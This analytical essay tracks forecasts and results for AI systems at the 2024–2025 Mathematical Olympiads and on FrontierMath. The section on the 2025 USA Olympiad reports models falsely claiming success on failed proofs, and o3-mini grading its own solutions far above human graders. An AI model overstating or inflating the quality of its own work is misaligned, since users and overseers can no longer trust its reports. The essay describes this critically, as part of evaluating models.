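People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand, which helped the program less than it might seem. Three of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and a translation that included the answer would have given away part of the solution. When Wieser (2024) announced the result to other Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, one of them immediately asked about this possibility. Buzzard replied that AlphaProof had found the answers itself, and that otherwise he would have been "ripping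 the claim to shreds". According to another participant, Gowers had explained that the program generated many possible answers and ruled out most of them with easy counterexamples.

A year later, Tao explained why such conditions matter. In a comment quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, he wrote that a team of students who might not even win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold if they had several days per problem, or if their team leader rewrote the questions in a more convenient form. He wasn't commenting on any particular AI result, but Google DeepMind had done both in 2024.

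### What the makers and the mathematicians had expected

Gowers helped mark AlphaProof's solutions. He told Roberts that his expectations were "quite high" because Google DeepMind had told him about its hopes a couple of weeks beforehand. The program met his expectations and once or twice went well beyond them. Yet he told the company that one of the program's constructions was well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art. The two remarks are consistent if what Google DeepMind told him beforehand had already raised his expectations above what the published research suggested. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reports that he said at the company's press briefing that he was surprised the program sometimes found the "magic key" to a problem.

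Google DeepMind's staff gave no odds of success before or after the Olympiad, but their preparations show that they thought success was possible. Two teams, each with about 20 researchers, worked on the Olympiad, and the staff moved a ceremonial gong into the room to strike whenever the system solved a problem. Afterwards Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research, told Roberts that they wanted to be perfect. Nature (2024) reported that the company by then considered itself on the verge of beating the world's best school students.

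Buzzard was impressed too, though he joked that any student would have solved more problems if given three days. Later that day he asked what the next challenge for AI should be if someone solved the Olympiad "by this time next year". He meant this as a hypothetical, not a forecast, and he remained pessimistic about AI in research mathematics because Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques.

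Epoch AI described AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 as a long, tedious case analysis that repeatedly applied the property given in the problem and resembled none of the seven solutions in the official marking guide. AlphaProof's proof for Problem 2 was also strange. It began with an induction on the number 12, and the first case contained all the substantial reasoning, which left the rest trivial. The proofs were correct, but the success of a program that relies on laborious methods depends heavily on whether the year's problems can be solved that way. A forecast for 2025 therefore had to account for the mix of problems on the exam.

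### A price of 69%

On Manifold, the probability that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025 rose 20 points when a news site briefly published the result too early, and another 30 when Google DeepMind announced it. The probability was 69% that day, which meant Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.65 bits from his bet with Christiano.

Past papers provide a check on that figure. By Epoch AI's count, four complete solutions had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, so an AI no better than the 2024 systems would have had roughly a 30% chance once it was fast enough. If Google DeepMind improved it until it could solve everything except hard combinatorics, its chance would have risen to about 70%. Only three of the ten papers had two combinatorics problems as hard as Problem 5 of 2024, and on the other seven the improved system could have solved at least five problems, which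 is always enough for gold. The price was therefore reasonable if the improvement was certain, but it allowed almost nothing for the chance that the company would fail, run out of time or lose interest.

Forecasts of when an AI would win gold had also moved earlier. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a series in which the median year was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The last of these was about a year too late.

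Systems that worked in ordinary language offered another route to gold besides AlphaProof. In its July announcement, Google DeepMind said it had tried one that needed no translation into Lean, and that the results showed great promise. It gave no score, so outsiders could learn little from the remark. Two months later OpenAI announced o1, and a trader on Manifold concluded, correctly as it turned out, that winning mathematics contests might require no special mathematical training, only a language model that could spend longer on hard problems.

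OpenAI's December results for o3-preview should have raised the odds further, but by less than the headlines suggested, since a good score on short-answer questions is weak evidence that a model can write proofs. The market price of a gold medal rose seven points when a trader proposed trying o3-mini on the 2024 Olympiad papers. But at some point after Christiano stated his terms and before the 2025 contest, it had fallen to 45%.

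### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The first good test of reasoning models on proofs came in March 2025. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, so the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. This contest helps select the American team for the international Olympiad, and has the same format and similar difficulty. Each model tried every problem four times. Two graders marked each solution, and all the graders had either been on a national Olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one.

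None of the six models in the first round averaged more than 2 points out of 42. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.9, although OpenAI had reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1-pro cost more per answer, with its runs totaling $228, but averaged only 1.2 points.

These models nearly always claimed success, even when they had failed, whereas students who fail to solve a problem usually know it. They checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it held in general, or called a crucial step trivial. Some of the errors seemed to come from training on short answers. On a problem that asked for all positive whole numbers with a certain property, Alibaba's QwQ correctly found that these were the even numbers, but then reasoned that it should submit a single boxed answer and gave 2.

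Petrov and colleagues also asked models to mark the solutions, giving them a correct proof and the marking scheme. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. This was a strong reason to expect slow progress, because training a model with such a generous grader would teach it to write confident but invalid proofs. The newer o4-mini's marks were much closer to those of the human graders, though it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

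This evidence should have lowered forecasts for language models a good deal, but hardly at all for AlphaProof, because Lean checks its proofs. A forecaster who gave AlphaProof a 60% chance of gold and language models a 20% chance, and treated the two as independent, would put the probability that at least one succeeds at 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68%. If the March results made her cut the language models' chance to 5%, that probability would fall only to 62%.

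Traders in Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* reasoned similarly. One wrote that language models had learned to take shortcuts and that AlphaProof was the best system for proofs. The terms were fairly generous, since the AI had to keep to the students' time limits but its developers could finish building it after the contest. One trader thought that at least one of many AlphaProof versions would very likely qualify by chance. The market's creator doubted this because no number of versions seemed likely to solve the combinatorics problems. The market price still implied a 69% chance of gold at some point after 2 April.

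Real-money markets put the chance of an AI gold at around 30% when Manifold was near 70%. A trader on Manifold suggested that the real-money markets probably required an open-source AI. If the two groups of traders otherwise agreed, these odds implied a 43% chance that an AI that won gold would also meet the stricter terms.

### The improvement from March to May

Scores rose in early April, when Petrov and colleagues added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 10.3 points, or about 25%. One trader suspected that the model had learned from solutions posted after the contest, but Petrov and colleagues list it among the models available before the problems became public. Among models added later, OpenAI's released o3 averaged 9.1 points, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 at a total cost of 91 cents. Nearly all these points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

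In May Google announced that Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, had scored about 49%, or roughly three complete solutions. The highest known score had been under 5% two months earlier. At that rate of improvement, it would have passed the level needed for gold by the middle of July.

There were good reasons not to trust the line, since it mixed different models, it relied on Google's own announcement for Google's result, and the remaining points were on harder problems. Still, the March results had persuaded many people that language models couldn't write proofs, and by late May that view was out of date. A forecaster who had cut her estimate for language models to 5% in March should have raised it most of the way back.

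### The last week

The table below lists the prices that can be dated, at least roughly. The last column gives the logarithmic penalty for an AI gold in July 2025.

| When | Price of an AI gold | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2024, after the silver-level result | 69% | 0.54 |
| Some time after 2 April 2025, under the looser terms | 69% | 0.54 |
| Between Christiano's statement of terms and the contest | 45% | 1.15 |
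| About a week before the result became known | 50% | 1.00 |
| Just before the result became known | 26% | 1.94 |

The last two figures come from a forum commenter who recalled them after the contest. The commenter did not say which market they referred to, and attributed the late fall to the lack of news that anyone was trying.

The companies' silence was a poor reason to sell. It would justify a fall from 50% to 26% only if silence were nearly three times as likely without a gold as with one. But a company with a gold-level result would have stayed silent for a few days anyway, while people graded the proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind had waited until three days after the Olympiad ended to announce its result, and in 2025 the organisers asked the companies that cooperated with them to wait about a week. Publicly available models had also done badly on the new problems, which may have pushed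 the price down further, but nobody expected a company to enter its public model.

### One forecast for AlphaProof and another for language models

In an analysis that Epoch AI published shortly before the contest, Greg Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, provided that Google released a result at all. The analysis did not give a single probability for AI systems as a group. Burnham found it odd that Google had said so little about AlphaProof for a year when it could have entered the system in other well-known competitions. He thought AlphaProof would most likely win gold through laborious work, and gave it only a 5% chance of impressing him with its creativity.

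For language models, he gave a 60% chance that at least one would solve three or more problems. Deep Think had solved a medium-difficulty problem on the American paper, so he reasoned that a model might solve four problems in July if both medium ones were similar to it, but only two if both needed more creativity. He had tried o4-mini a hundred times on Problem 5 from 2024, which needed that creativity, and it had failed every time. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that an earlier round of models could solve at best the easiest of the 2024 problems.

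Burnham didn't give a separate probability for a language model winning gold, but he put the chance of one solving Problem 3 or Problem 6 at 5%. Any five of the six problems include at least one of those two, so his forecast implied at most a 5% chance of the five-problem score that models went on to achieve. A language model could still have won gold with four problems in a year with a low cutoff.

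Burnham's forecast was more accurate about whether an AI would reach gold than about what kind of AI would do it. He thought an AI gold was more likely than not, but the gold-level systems of July 2025, including OpenAI's and Google's, were language models. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google's result. After OpenAI's announcement, Burnham said he was fairly happy with his predictions but hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

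The markets did not reflect this distinction because they paid out for a gold by any kind of AI. A trader who bought at 69% because of AlphaProof was right about the gold but wrong about which system would win it. The price also did not show the disagreement over which kind of system would win, which mattered more than the medal. A gold from AlphaProof would have been a small improvement in a specialised program, while one from a language model meant that developers had found a way to train general systems on work that is hard to check.

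### What OpenAI's team remembered

The three members of OpenAI's team described their expectations a few weeks after the contest, in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei recalled that in his first week at the company, Noam Brown, a researcher who had earlier built AI systems for poker, asked him when its model would win Olympiad gold. Wei thought a gold in 2025 was "really unlikely". Brown later joined Wei's attempt.

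The ideas behind the winning model came together about six months before the interview. Brown said colleagues were sceptical when Wei proposed them but thought he should be free to try. The first encouraging sign was progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Petrov and colleagues' grading experiment had exposed this obstacle publicly, but outsiders had no way of knowing that OpenAI was getting past it.

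About two months before the contest, Brown discussed a bet with another OpenAI researcher. Brown was willing to bet on gold. The colleague said there was really no chance and would gladly have bet against it at two-to-one odds, risking $2 to win $1. That bet breaks even if the probability of gold is one third, so the colleague must have thought the chance was lower, as Brown explained. If Brown would have accepted the other side at those odds, he must have thought it was higher. They never made the bet because the colleague felt it would be bad form to bet against his own company's team.

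One third is only an upper limit on the colleague's probability, and "really no chance" suggests a much lower number. The colleague's penalty would have been 1.6 bits at exactly one third and 4.3 bits at 5%.

Hsu recalled that the mood was not very optimistic. A month or two before the contest, she said, the model still had to improve quite a bit. By the end, Wei thought they had a strong chance but couldn't be certain, because some sets of problems would suit the model much better than others. Burnham, an outside observer, had stressed the same uncertainty.

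That conversation suggests that at least one OpenAI researcher put the chance of gold in May below the public market odds, but the researcher was judging only OpenAI's model, while the markets would also pay out if Google won gold. If OpenAI had a one-third chance and Google an even chance, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one gold would be two thirds. Both companies faced the same six problems, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but it could easily exceed one third.

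### How much weight the recollections can bear

These accounts all come from people who had just succeeded. Their success seems more impressive if few people believed in the project, and in Brown's account he was the one willing to bet on it. The colleague is unnamed, and neither man is known to have written down his odds. Wei's first guess has no exact date, so it can't be compared with what outsiders were saying at the time.

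Brown said something similar on the day of the announcement, before retelling could exaggerate the story. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best systems can do months before anyone else, but that this result was new and had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. That is believable, since three people made the final push. But "many researchers" doesn't include those three, who had watched the model improve. The recollections are better evidence that people inside OpenAI disagreed than that the whole company failed to expect the result.

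Google DeepMind's staff don't appear to have given a comparable account of their expectations for 2025. Their ambitions in July 2024 are on record, but not how likely they thought success was in 2025, so OpenAI's experience can't be taken as representative of both companies.

An estimate from OpenAI in May 2025 of its model's chance of winning might not have helped outsiders much, because its researchers disagreed and an average of their views could have been lower than the market price. News that a language model was improving at proofs would have been more useful. Burnham's 5% estimate was based on the absence of such evidence, and OpenAI could have provided that evidence without predicting the result.

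## The gold-level results of July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved the first five of the six Olympiad problems. Both models scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold cutoff. Unlike Google DeepMind's silver-level system of 2024, the new models read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits.

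### How the two companies ran their attempts

In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes Alex Wei's description of the conditions for OpenAI's attempt. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or any tools, so it couldn't run code or check a proof in Lean.

The team told Sequoia Capital that they entered the first day's problems at about one in the morning, once the students had finished and the problems were online. Sheryl Hsu kept the systems stable while Wei read the model's partial work. Noam Brown couldn't judge the proofs, but he could tell from the model's notes how it was doing. The model often wrote "good" when it seemed to have worked something out, and wrote "seems hard" when it was stuck. On Problem 6 it ended with "no answer".

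Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Luong and Lockhart report that the model's instructions included general hints on approaching Olympiad problems, and that it had access to a selected set of good solutions to mathematics problems. They don't make clear whether it could consult these solutions during the contest or had only trained on them. Students can also study old solutions beforehand, but they can't take them into the exam. Brown said that OpenAI's model had no such material to look up.

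### Who marked the proofs

At the Olympiad, graders called coordinators write a marking scheme for each problem before they see any student's work. They then read the solutions and agree on each mark with the student's team leader. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (vEnhance, 2025) describes doing this for Problem 3. The scheme was so harsh that he sometimes had to call the head of his grading team over to convince a leader it was real.

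OpenAI instead hired three former Olympiad medallists, who each marked every proof and had to agree on the score. They didn't have the official marking schemes, which aren't public. In a Lean community discussion in June, Joseph Myers had said that a proper comparison with students would require those schemes, and that AI developers should already have been asking the organisers for coordinators to do the marking.

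Marking schemes matter most for partial credit, and OpenAI claimed no partial credit. But losing one point would have cost it the gold, so even a small gap in a proof mattered. The best evidence that the proofs had no gaps is that OpenAI published them unedited, after considering having ChatGPT rewrite them to be more readable. A reader in the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* checked both companies' solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, although OpenAI's proof for Problem 4 had long stretches that made no progress.

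Google DeepMind said that Olympiad coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said the graders had found the solutions clear and precise. Some graders objected to the word "officially". One of them wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that such claims were "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators is very different from going through the people who ran the marking. This grader and the coordinator in *A brief perspective* both recall employees of an AI company, which neither names, approaching graders with laptops at the closing celebrations and asking them to mark solutions on the spot.

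Dolinar's confirmation is a good reason to trust the marks, but it covers only the answers. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, he says the organisers couldn't validate the companies' methods, how much computation they used or whether people had helped, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts of these. Tao also pointed out that a team's results would look much better if its leader could submit only the best of six students' solutions, or quietly withdraw when none was good enough. An AI company can do both, so the public may never hear of a failed attempt.

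### The dispute over the announcement

According to Brown, the Olympiad's organisers had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to propose a formal contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on ordinary language, and nobody offered it an alternative. The companies that cooperated met the organisers during the Olympiad and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July, so that attention would stay on the students.

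OpenAI wasn't at that meeting and announced its result on 19 July. Brown said he had told one organiser beforehand, who asked him to wait until the closing ceremony was over, and that OpenAI had done so. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reports that a coordinator disputed the timing. But *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, puts the announcement within an hour after the students received their medals, which supports Brown. The grader was still disappointed and thought the students deserved much more than an hour. Google DeepMind got permission to publish on 21 July, while Harmonic, a smaller company that also had a gold-level result, waited until 28 July.

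### Two systems that wrote formal proofs

Harmonic's system, described in *Aristotle* (2025), also solved the first five problems, but wrote its proofs in Lean. A language model drafts an ordinary proof, breaks it into short intermediate results and translates each into Lean. A search program then tries to prove them, and the model revises the plan if any fail. In one draft for Problem 4, the model confused a sequence that falls at some point with one that keeps falling. The translation into Lean exposed the mistake, and the system corrected it.

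People at Harmonic translated the problem statements into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for a number, a language model that could run code proposed candidate answers. Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, ran many copies in parallel, and retrained the model on its own attempts during the contest.

For the harder problems, ByteDance's system used a different method, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025). It guesses thousands of facts that might hold in a problem, tries to prove or disprove each, and uses the most helpful ones in the main proof. This can take days. A separate program solved the geometry problem in two seconds. The system proved Problem 1, the easiest for people, only after the organisers' deadline of 18 July. *Aristotle* counts ByteDance's result as gold, but by the deadline the system had only four complete proofs, worth 28 points.

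| System | Form of proof | Known human preparation | Check on the proofs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | Ordinary language | None for these problems | Three former medallists | 5 |
| Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary language | General hints, collected solutions | Olympiad coordinators | 5 |
| Aristotle | Lean, plus a geometry program | Translated problem statements | Software | 5 |
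| Seed-Prover | Lean, plus a geometry program | Translated problem statements | Software | 4 by the deadline, 5 later |

### What is known about the methods

ByteDance could train its prover with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such checker for proofs written in ordinary prose. Hsu told Scientific American that being able to grade outputs "that aren't single answers" had contributed a lot to the result. She didn't say whether the grader was the same model, another model or something else.

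Brown said o1 had thought for seconds and this model for hours. This model had to stay consistent throughout, and some of its published proofs run to five or ten pages. Longer reasoning also slows research, because a model that thinks for a month takes a month to test.

Both companies' systems ran several lines of reasoning at once, and Deep Think can also combine them before it answers. Brown said OpenAI's method involved several agents, but that the team probably couldn't go into much detail. The companies didn't disclose how many attempts their systems made, how they chose the final proof or what the computation cost. One observer guessed, with 80% confidence, that a run had cost more than a million dollars.

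OpenAI's researchers said they had built nothing specially for the Olympiad. That is believable for the training method, though Brown also said they had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data. Google DeepMind prepared more specifically, using hints and extra theorem-proving data. Two months later, Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that a version of Deep Think had also reached gold level in programming, and that this result built directly on the Olympiad work. This is some evidence that the methods transfer, but little evidence that they transfer to tasks that are hard to check, because a computer can test a program automatically.

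### Problem 3, step by step

Problem 3 was the hardest that any of the systems solved. It concerns functions *f* that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers. Such a function is "bonza" if *f*(*a*) divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for every *a* and *b*. Contestants had to find the smallest number *c* such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every bonza function and every *n*. The answer is 4. Epoch AI outlined Chen's solution in five steps and found that the language models' proofs followed the same approach with minor variations.

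1. Let *a* and *b* both equal *n*. Then *f*(*n*) divides *n*ⁿ − *f*(*n*)ᶠ⁽ⁿ⁾. It also divides the second term, so it must divide *n*ⁿ. For a prime *p*, this means that *f*(*p*) is either 1 or a power of *p*.

2. Suppose *f*(*p*) is greater than 1 for some prime *p*, and let *a* = *p*. By Fermat's little theorem, *b*ᵖ leaves the same remainder as *b* when divided by *p*, and *f*(*b*)ᶠ⁽ᵖ⁾ leaves the same remainder as *f*(*b*). So *p* divides *b* − *f*(*b*) for every *b*. If infinitely many primes do this, *b* − *f*(*b*) must be 0, and *f*(*n*) = *n* for every *n*. If only finitely many do, every large prime *q* has *f*(*q*) = 1, so *p* divides *q* − 1 for every large prime *q*. That is true of 2 but of no odd prime. So either *f*(*n*) = *n* throughout, or *f*(*p*) = 1 for every odd prime.

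3. In the second case, suppose an odd prime *r* divides *f*(*n*), and let *a* = *n* and *b* = *r*. Since *f*(*r*) = 1, *r* would have to divide *r*ⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So *f*(*n*) is a power of 2 (possibly 1).

4. Let *a* = *n* and *b* = 3. Then *f*(*n*) divides 3ⁿ − 1. When *n* is even, the largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest that divides *n*. For example, 3⁴ − 1 = 80 = 16 × 5. When *n* is odd, step 1 gives *f*(*n*) = 1. So *f*(*n*) is never more than 4*n*.

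5. The limit of 4*n* is reachable. Let *f*(*n*) be 1 for odd *n*, 16 for *n* = 4 and 2 for every other even number. This function is bonza, because the fourth power of an odd number always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 16, and the fourth power of an even number leaves 0. And *f*(4) is 4 × 4.

OpenAI's model wrote step 3 in clipped phrases such as "impossible. So cannot," but its logic was the same as a person's. Aristotle, working in Lean, introduced the set of primes with *f*(*p*) greater than 1, which the problem doesn't mention. This set is the idea behind step 2.

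In nearly every step, you put a well-chosen number into the condition and see what follows, and primes are a natural choice in a problem about divisibility. Chen got up at five to try the problem and had written out a full solution by six. He normally counts himself lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 in four and a half hours, and he knew at once that the medal cutoffs would be high. Burnham noted that over 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years.

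### Why Problem 6 defeated every system

The grid in Problem 6 has 2025 rows and 2025 columns. The solver must place rectangular tiles that don't overlap so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal uncovered. Every row then needs a strip on each side of its uncovered square, except the first and last rows, which need only one strip each, for a total of 4,048 tiles.

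On a grid with four rows, the diagonal method needs six tiles, but five are enough if the gaps form a pinwheel. In the diagram, each letter marks one tile and the dots mark the gaps.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | · | B | B |
| A | C | C | · |
| · | C | C | D |
| E | E | · | D |

A larger version of the pattern uses 2,112 tiles on the 2025-row grid, little more than half the obvious answer. The solver must then prove that no arrangement uses fewer. In one proof, the solver reads the gaps from left to right and finds the longest sequence that only rises and the longest that only falls. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that the product of their lengths is at least 2025, so the sum is at least 90. The hard part is showing that the number of tiles is at least 2025 plus that sum minus 3, which gives 2,112. The problem doesn't mention rising or falling sequences, so the solver has to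 think of them.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) includes an attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro that shows how a model could go wrong. The model finds the arrangement with 4,048 tiles and then tries to prove it optimal. It assumes that every tile lies either entirely to the left of the gaps in its rows or entirely to the right. Tile C in the small grid is a counterexample, because it lies to the left of the gap in the second row and to the right of the gap in the third.

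OpenAI used a lot of computation on Problem 6. Wei thought he couldn't have solved it himself in months, even with a big hint. He said models do better on problems that break down into many small steps, whereas combinatorics often requires a leap of insight. ByteDance's results fit this, as Seed-Prover proved 72 of 85 past Olympiad algebra problems but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. Still, only five of the 630 students had perfect scores, so failing Problem 6 doesn't show that the models were weak by human standards.

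### Epoch AI's case that little was learned

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the gold medals gave little information about progress, because the exam had an unusual gap in difficulty. The first five problems had MOHS difficulty ratings of 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth had 50. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Since 2000, only one other exam had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had been rated 50.

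AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and Deep Think solved one rated 30 in May 2025. A system that can solve problems rated up to 30 and a much better one that can solve problems rated up to 45 would both solve exactly five problems on the 2025 paper, so the score doesn't show which kind of system produced it. For the same reason, Epoch AI thought the result couldn't show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

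MathArena tested publicly available models by having each one write 32 solutions to a problem and choose between them in a knockout tournament. It did this four times per problem and had people mark the winners. Of the models available before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 31.6% of the points, or about 13 out of 42. It solved Problem 3 in at least one of its four tries and came fairly close on Problems 4 and 5. MathArena thought fixing relatively minor logical errors could soon improve the models' scores a great deal.

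MOHS ratings measure difficulty for people, however, and Problem 1 was harder for AI than for people. It asks how many of *n* lines covering a triangle of points can avoid three given directions. A person sees that for larger triangles one line must run along a side, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle. Epoch AI found that the language models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step, perhaps because they lack spatial intuition. ByteDance finished the problem late, and no public model solved it. Solving it was therefore more of an advance for AI than its rating suggests, though Epoch AI guessed that the models had just needed more time to work around the geometry.

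### Gemini 2.5 Pro with added checking

Epoch AI also mentioned Huang and Yang's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach gold level without further training if software made it check its own work. In their procedure, the model writes a solution and then tries to improve it in another query, because Gemini's limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per query is too low for a typical Olympiad problem. The same model, instructed to grade strictly, then lists the errors and gaps. It corrects them and checks the solution again. The software accepts a solution only if it passes five checks in a row.

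If each check misses a certain error 30% of the time, and the checks are independent, the error gets through all five about one time in 400. The real rate is probably higher, since a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again.

The paper largely supports the claim. In their first experiments, Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. It later solved both problems without these hints, but needed more computation. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 also solved five of the six problems with the same method. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data could have included the solutions, but the other two models' data couldn't have. Huang and Yang give the result as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%.

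This was a weaker test than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Huang and Yang worked on the problems after the contest, could run the procedure as often as they needed, and offered the proofs they published as evidence. But MathArena later ran their code on a new contest for university students, and it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved the model from 92nd to third among 434 contestants. The improvement was evidently real, and it came from software that anyone could have written around a model already on sale.

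### Five complete proofs

Epoch AI conceded that the companies' models had shown a new kind of reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five of its proofs were complete. This is much harder than solving each problem occasionally. A system that completes each proof with probability *p* will complete all five with probability *p*⁵, if its failures are independent. At 80% per problem, it succeeds about a third of the time, and it needs 87% for an even chance. In MathArena's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 38% of the points on the first five problems. A model that completed 38% of its proofs would get all five less than once in a hundred tries.

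These figures apply to each whole system, including any parallel attempts and the method of choosing between them. Single attempts by OpenAI's model may well have failed often. But choosing the right proof without outside help also takes judgement, and the public models had shown very little of it when marking their own work in March. OpenAI's model also detected that it had no solution to Problem 6. Brown told Sequoia Capital about a Stanford mathematician who had been sending him the same research problem each time a new reasoning model came out. Earlier models had returned wrong answers, while this one responded that it couldn't solve the problem.

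The language models also matched systems that companies had built specifically for formal proof. Aristotle and Seed-Prover could check every step in Lean, but they solved no problem that the language models had missed. If OpenAI's account of its training is right, a general method was enough to reach the same score. The formal systems still have one advantage, because Lean checks their proofs and nobody had to hire medallists to read them.

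### How much the easy paper helped

Suppose the 2025 models could solve every easy and medium problem but no hard ones. On a typical exam they would have solved four problems, which was enough for gold in only three of the previous ten years, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* The 2025 exam had a fifth problem they could solve, so on this assumption the choice of problems more than tripled their chance of gold.

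If the models could also solve one typical hard problem, they would have won gold in any of those years, and the easy exam hardly mattered. Nobody can tell from the July results whether they could, because no problem had a rating between 25 and 50, the range where Chen had wanted to see how the models would do.

The easy paper also had a disadvantage for the models. Because so many students solved the first five problems, the gold cutoff rose to 35, and a system that scored nothing on Problem 6 needed full marks on the other five. With the 2024 cutoff of 29, it could have lost six points on those five and still won gold. Winning gold therefore required less mathematical ability than usual but more reliability.

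The models' ability was the least surprising part of the result, since public models came close on some of the same problems and needed only extra checking to solve five. Their reliability was more surprising, because public models had done so badly at proofs in March. The biggest surprise was that the gold came from language models, when Burnham had expected it to come from AlphaProof. The exam was easy, which partly explains his error but not how language models had learned to write complete proofs without Lean to check them.

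## Later forecasts compared with the results of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who had seen o3-preview's FrontierMath score predicted the following year's progress well. The AI Digest, a publication about AI trends, asked 421 people what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. In 2026 most forecasts were too low again, first on FrontierMath and then, by much more, on research mathematics.

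### The AI Digest survey

Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, describes them as fairly junior. About three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their views were closer to those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament than to those of its superforecasters.

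Forecasts differed greatly depending on whether they were made before or after OpenAI's announcement in December 2024, which raised the best published FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. These medians were roughly 28% and 45% if the errors are relative, or roughly 11% and 51% if they are in percentage points. In either case, the overall median was close to the result partly because low and high forecasts cancelled out.

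Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, finished third of the 421 even though she answered a week before the announcement. She writes in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her forecasting skill evidently didn't make up for not having the announced number. People who answered later already knew that reasoning models worked, so they only had to guess how much further the method would go in a year.

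The later respondents also started from a misleading figure. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, but the survey's organisers settled the question with Epoch AI's, and the highest score Epoch AI has measured for o3 is about 18.7%. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the analysis also forecast too high a score. In May 2025, the researcher expected the year's best score to be clearly above 50%, and thought even 75% was reasonable, because three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But the difficulty tiers did not reliably show which problems a model could solve, partly because models can guess some answers with an informal argument.

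Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On FrontierMath, 76.5% of the 132 valid ranges contained it, and the average over the survey's five benchmarks was 81%. That is close to the ideal 80%, though 132 ranges for one event are much weaker evidence of calibration than ranges for 132 events would be. Besiroglu's range from before o3, 14% to 60%, also contained the result. The respondents were less accurate about revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the real figure.

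### FrontierMath from 41% to 94%

In August 2025, weeks after the Olympiad results, the writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), this was more bullish than most forecasts. The AI Digest respondents had correctly expected a higher score by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. That month, AI also solved the last of the Tier 4 problems. Each had then been solved by at least one system, which is a lower bar than one system solving them all in a single run.

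Todd gives two reasons for his error. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged gains in scores by the points added instead of the ratio. On a steady exponential curve, a score that rises from 2% to 4% will later rise from 10% to 20% in the same length of time, not from 10% to 12%.

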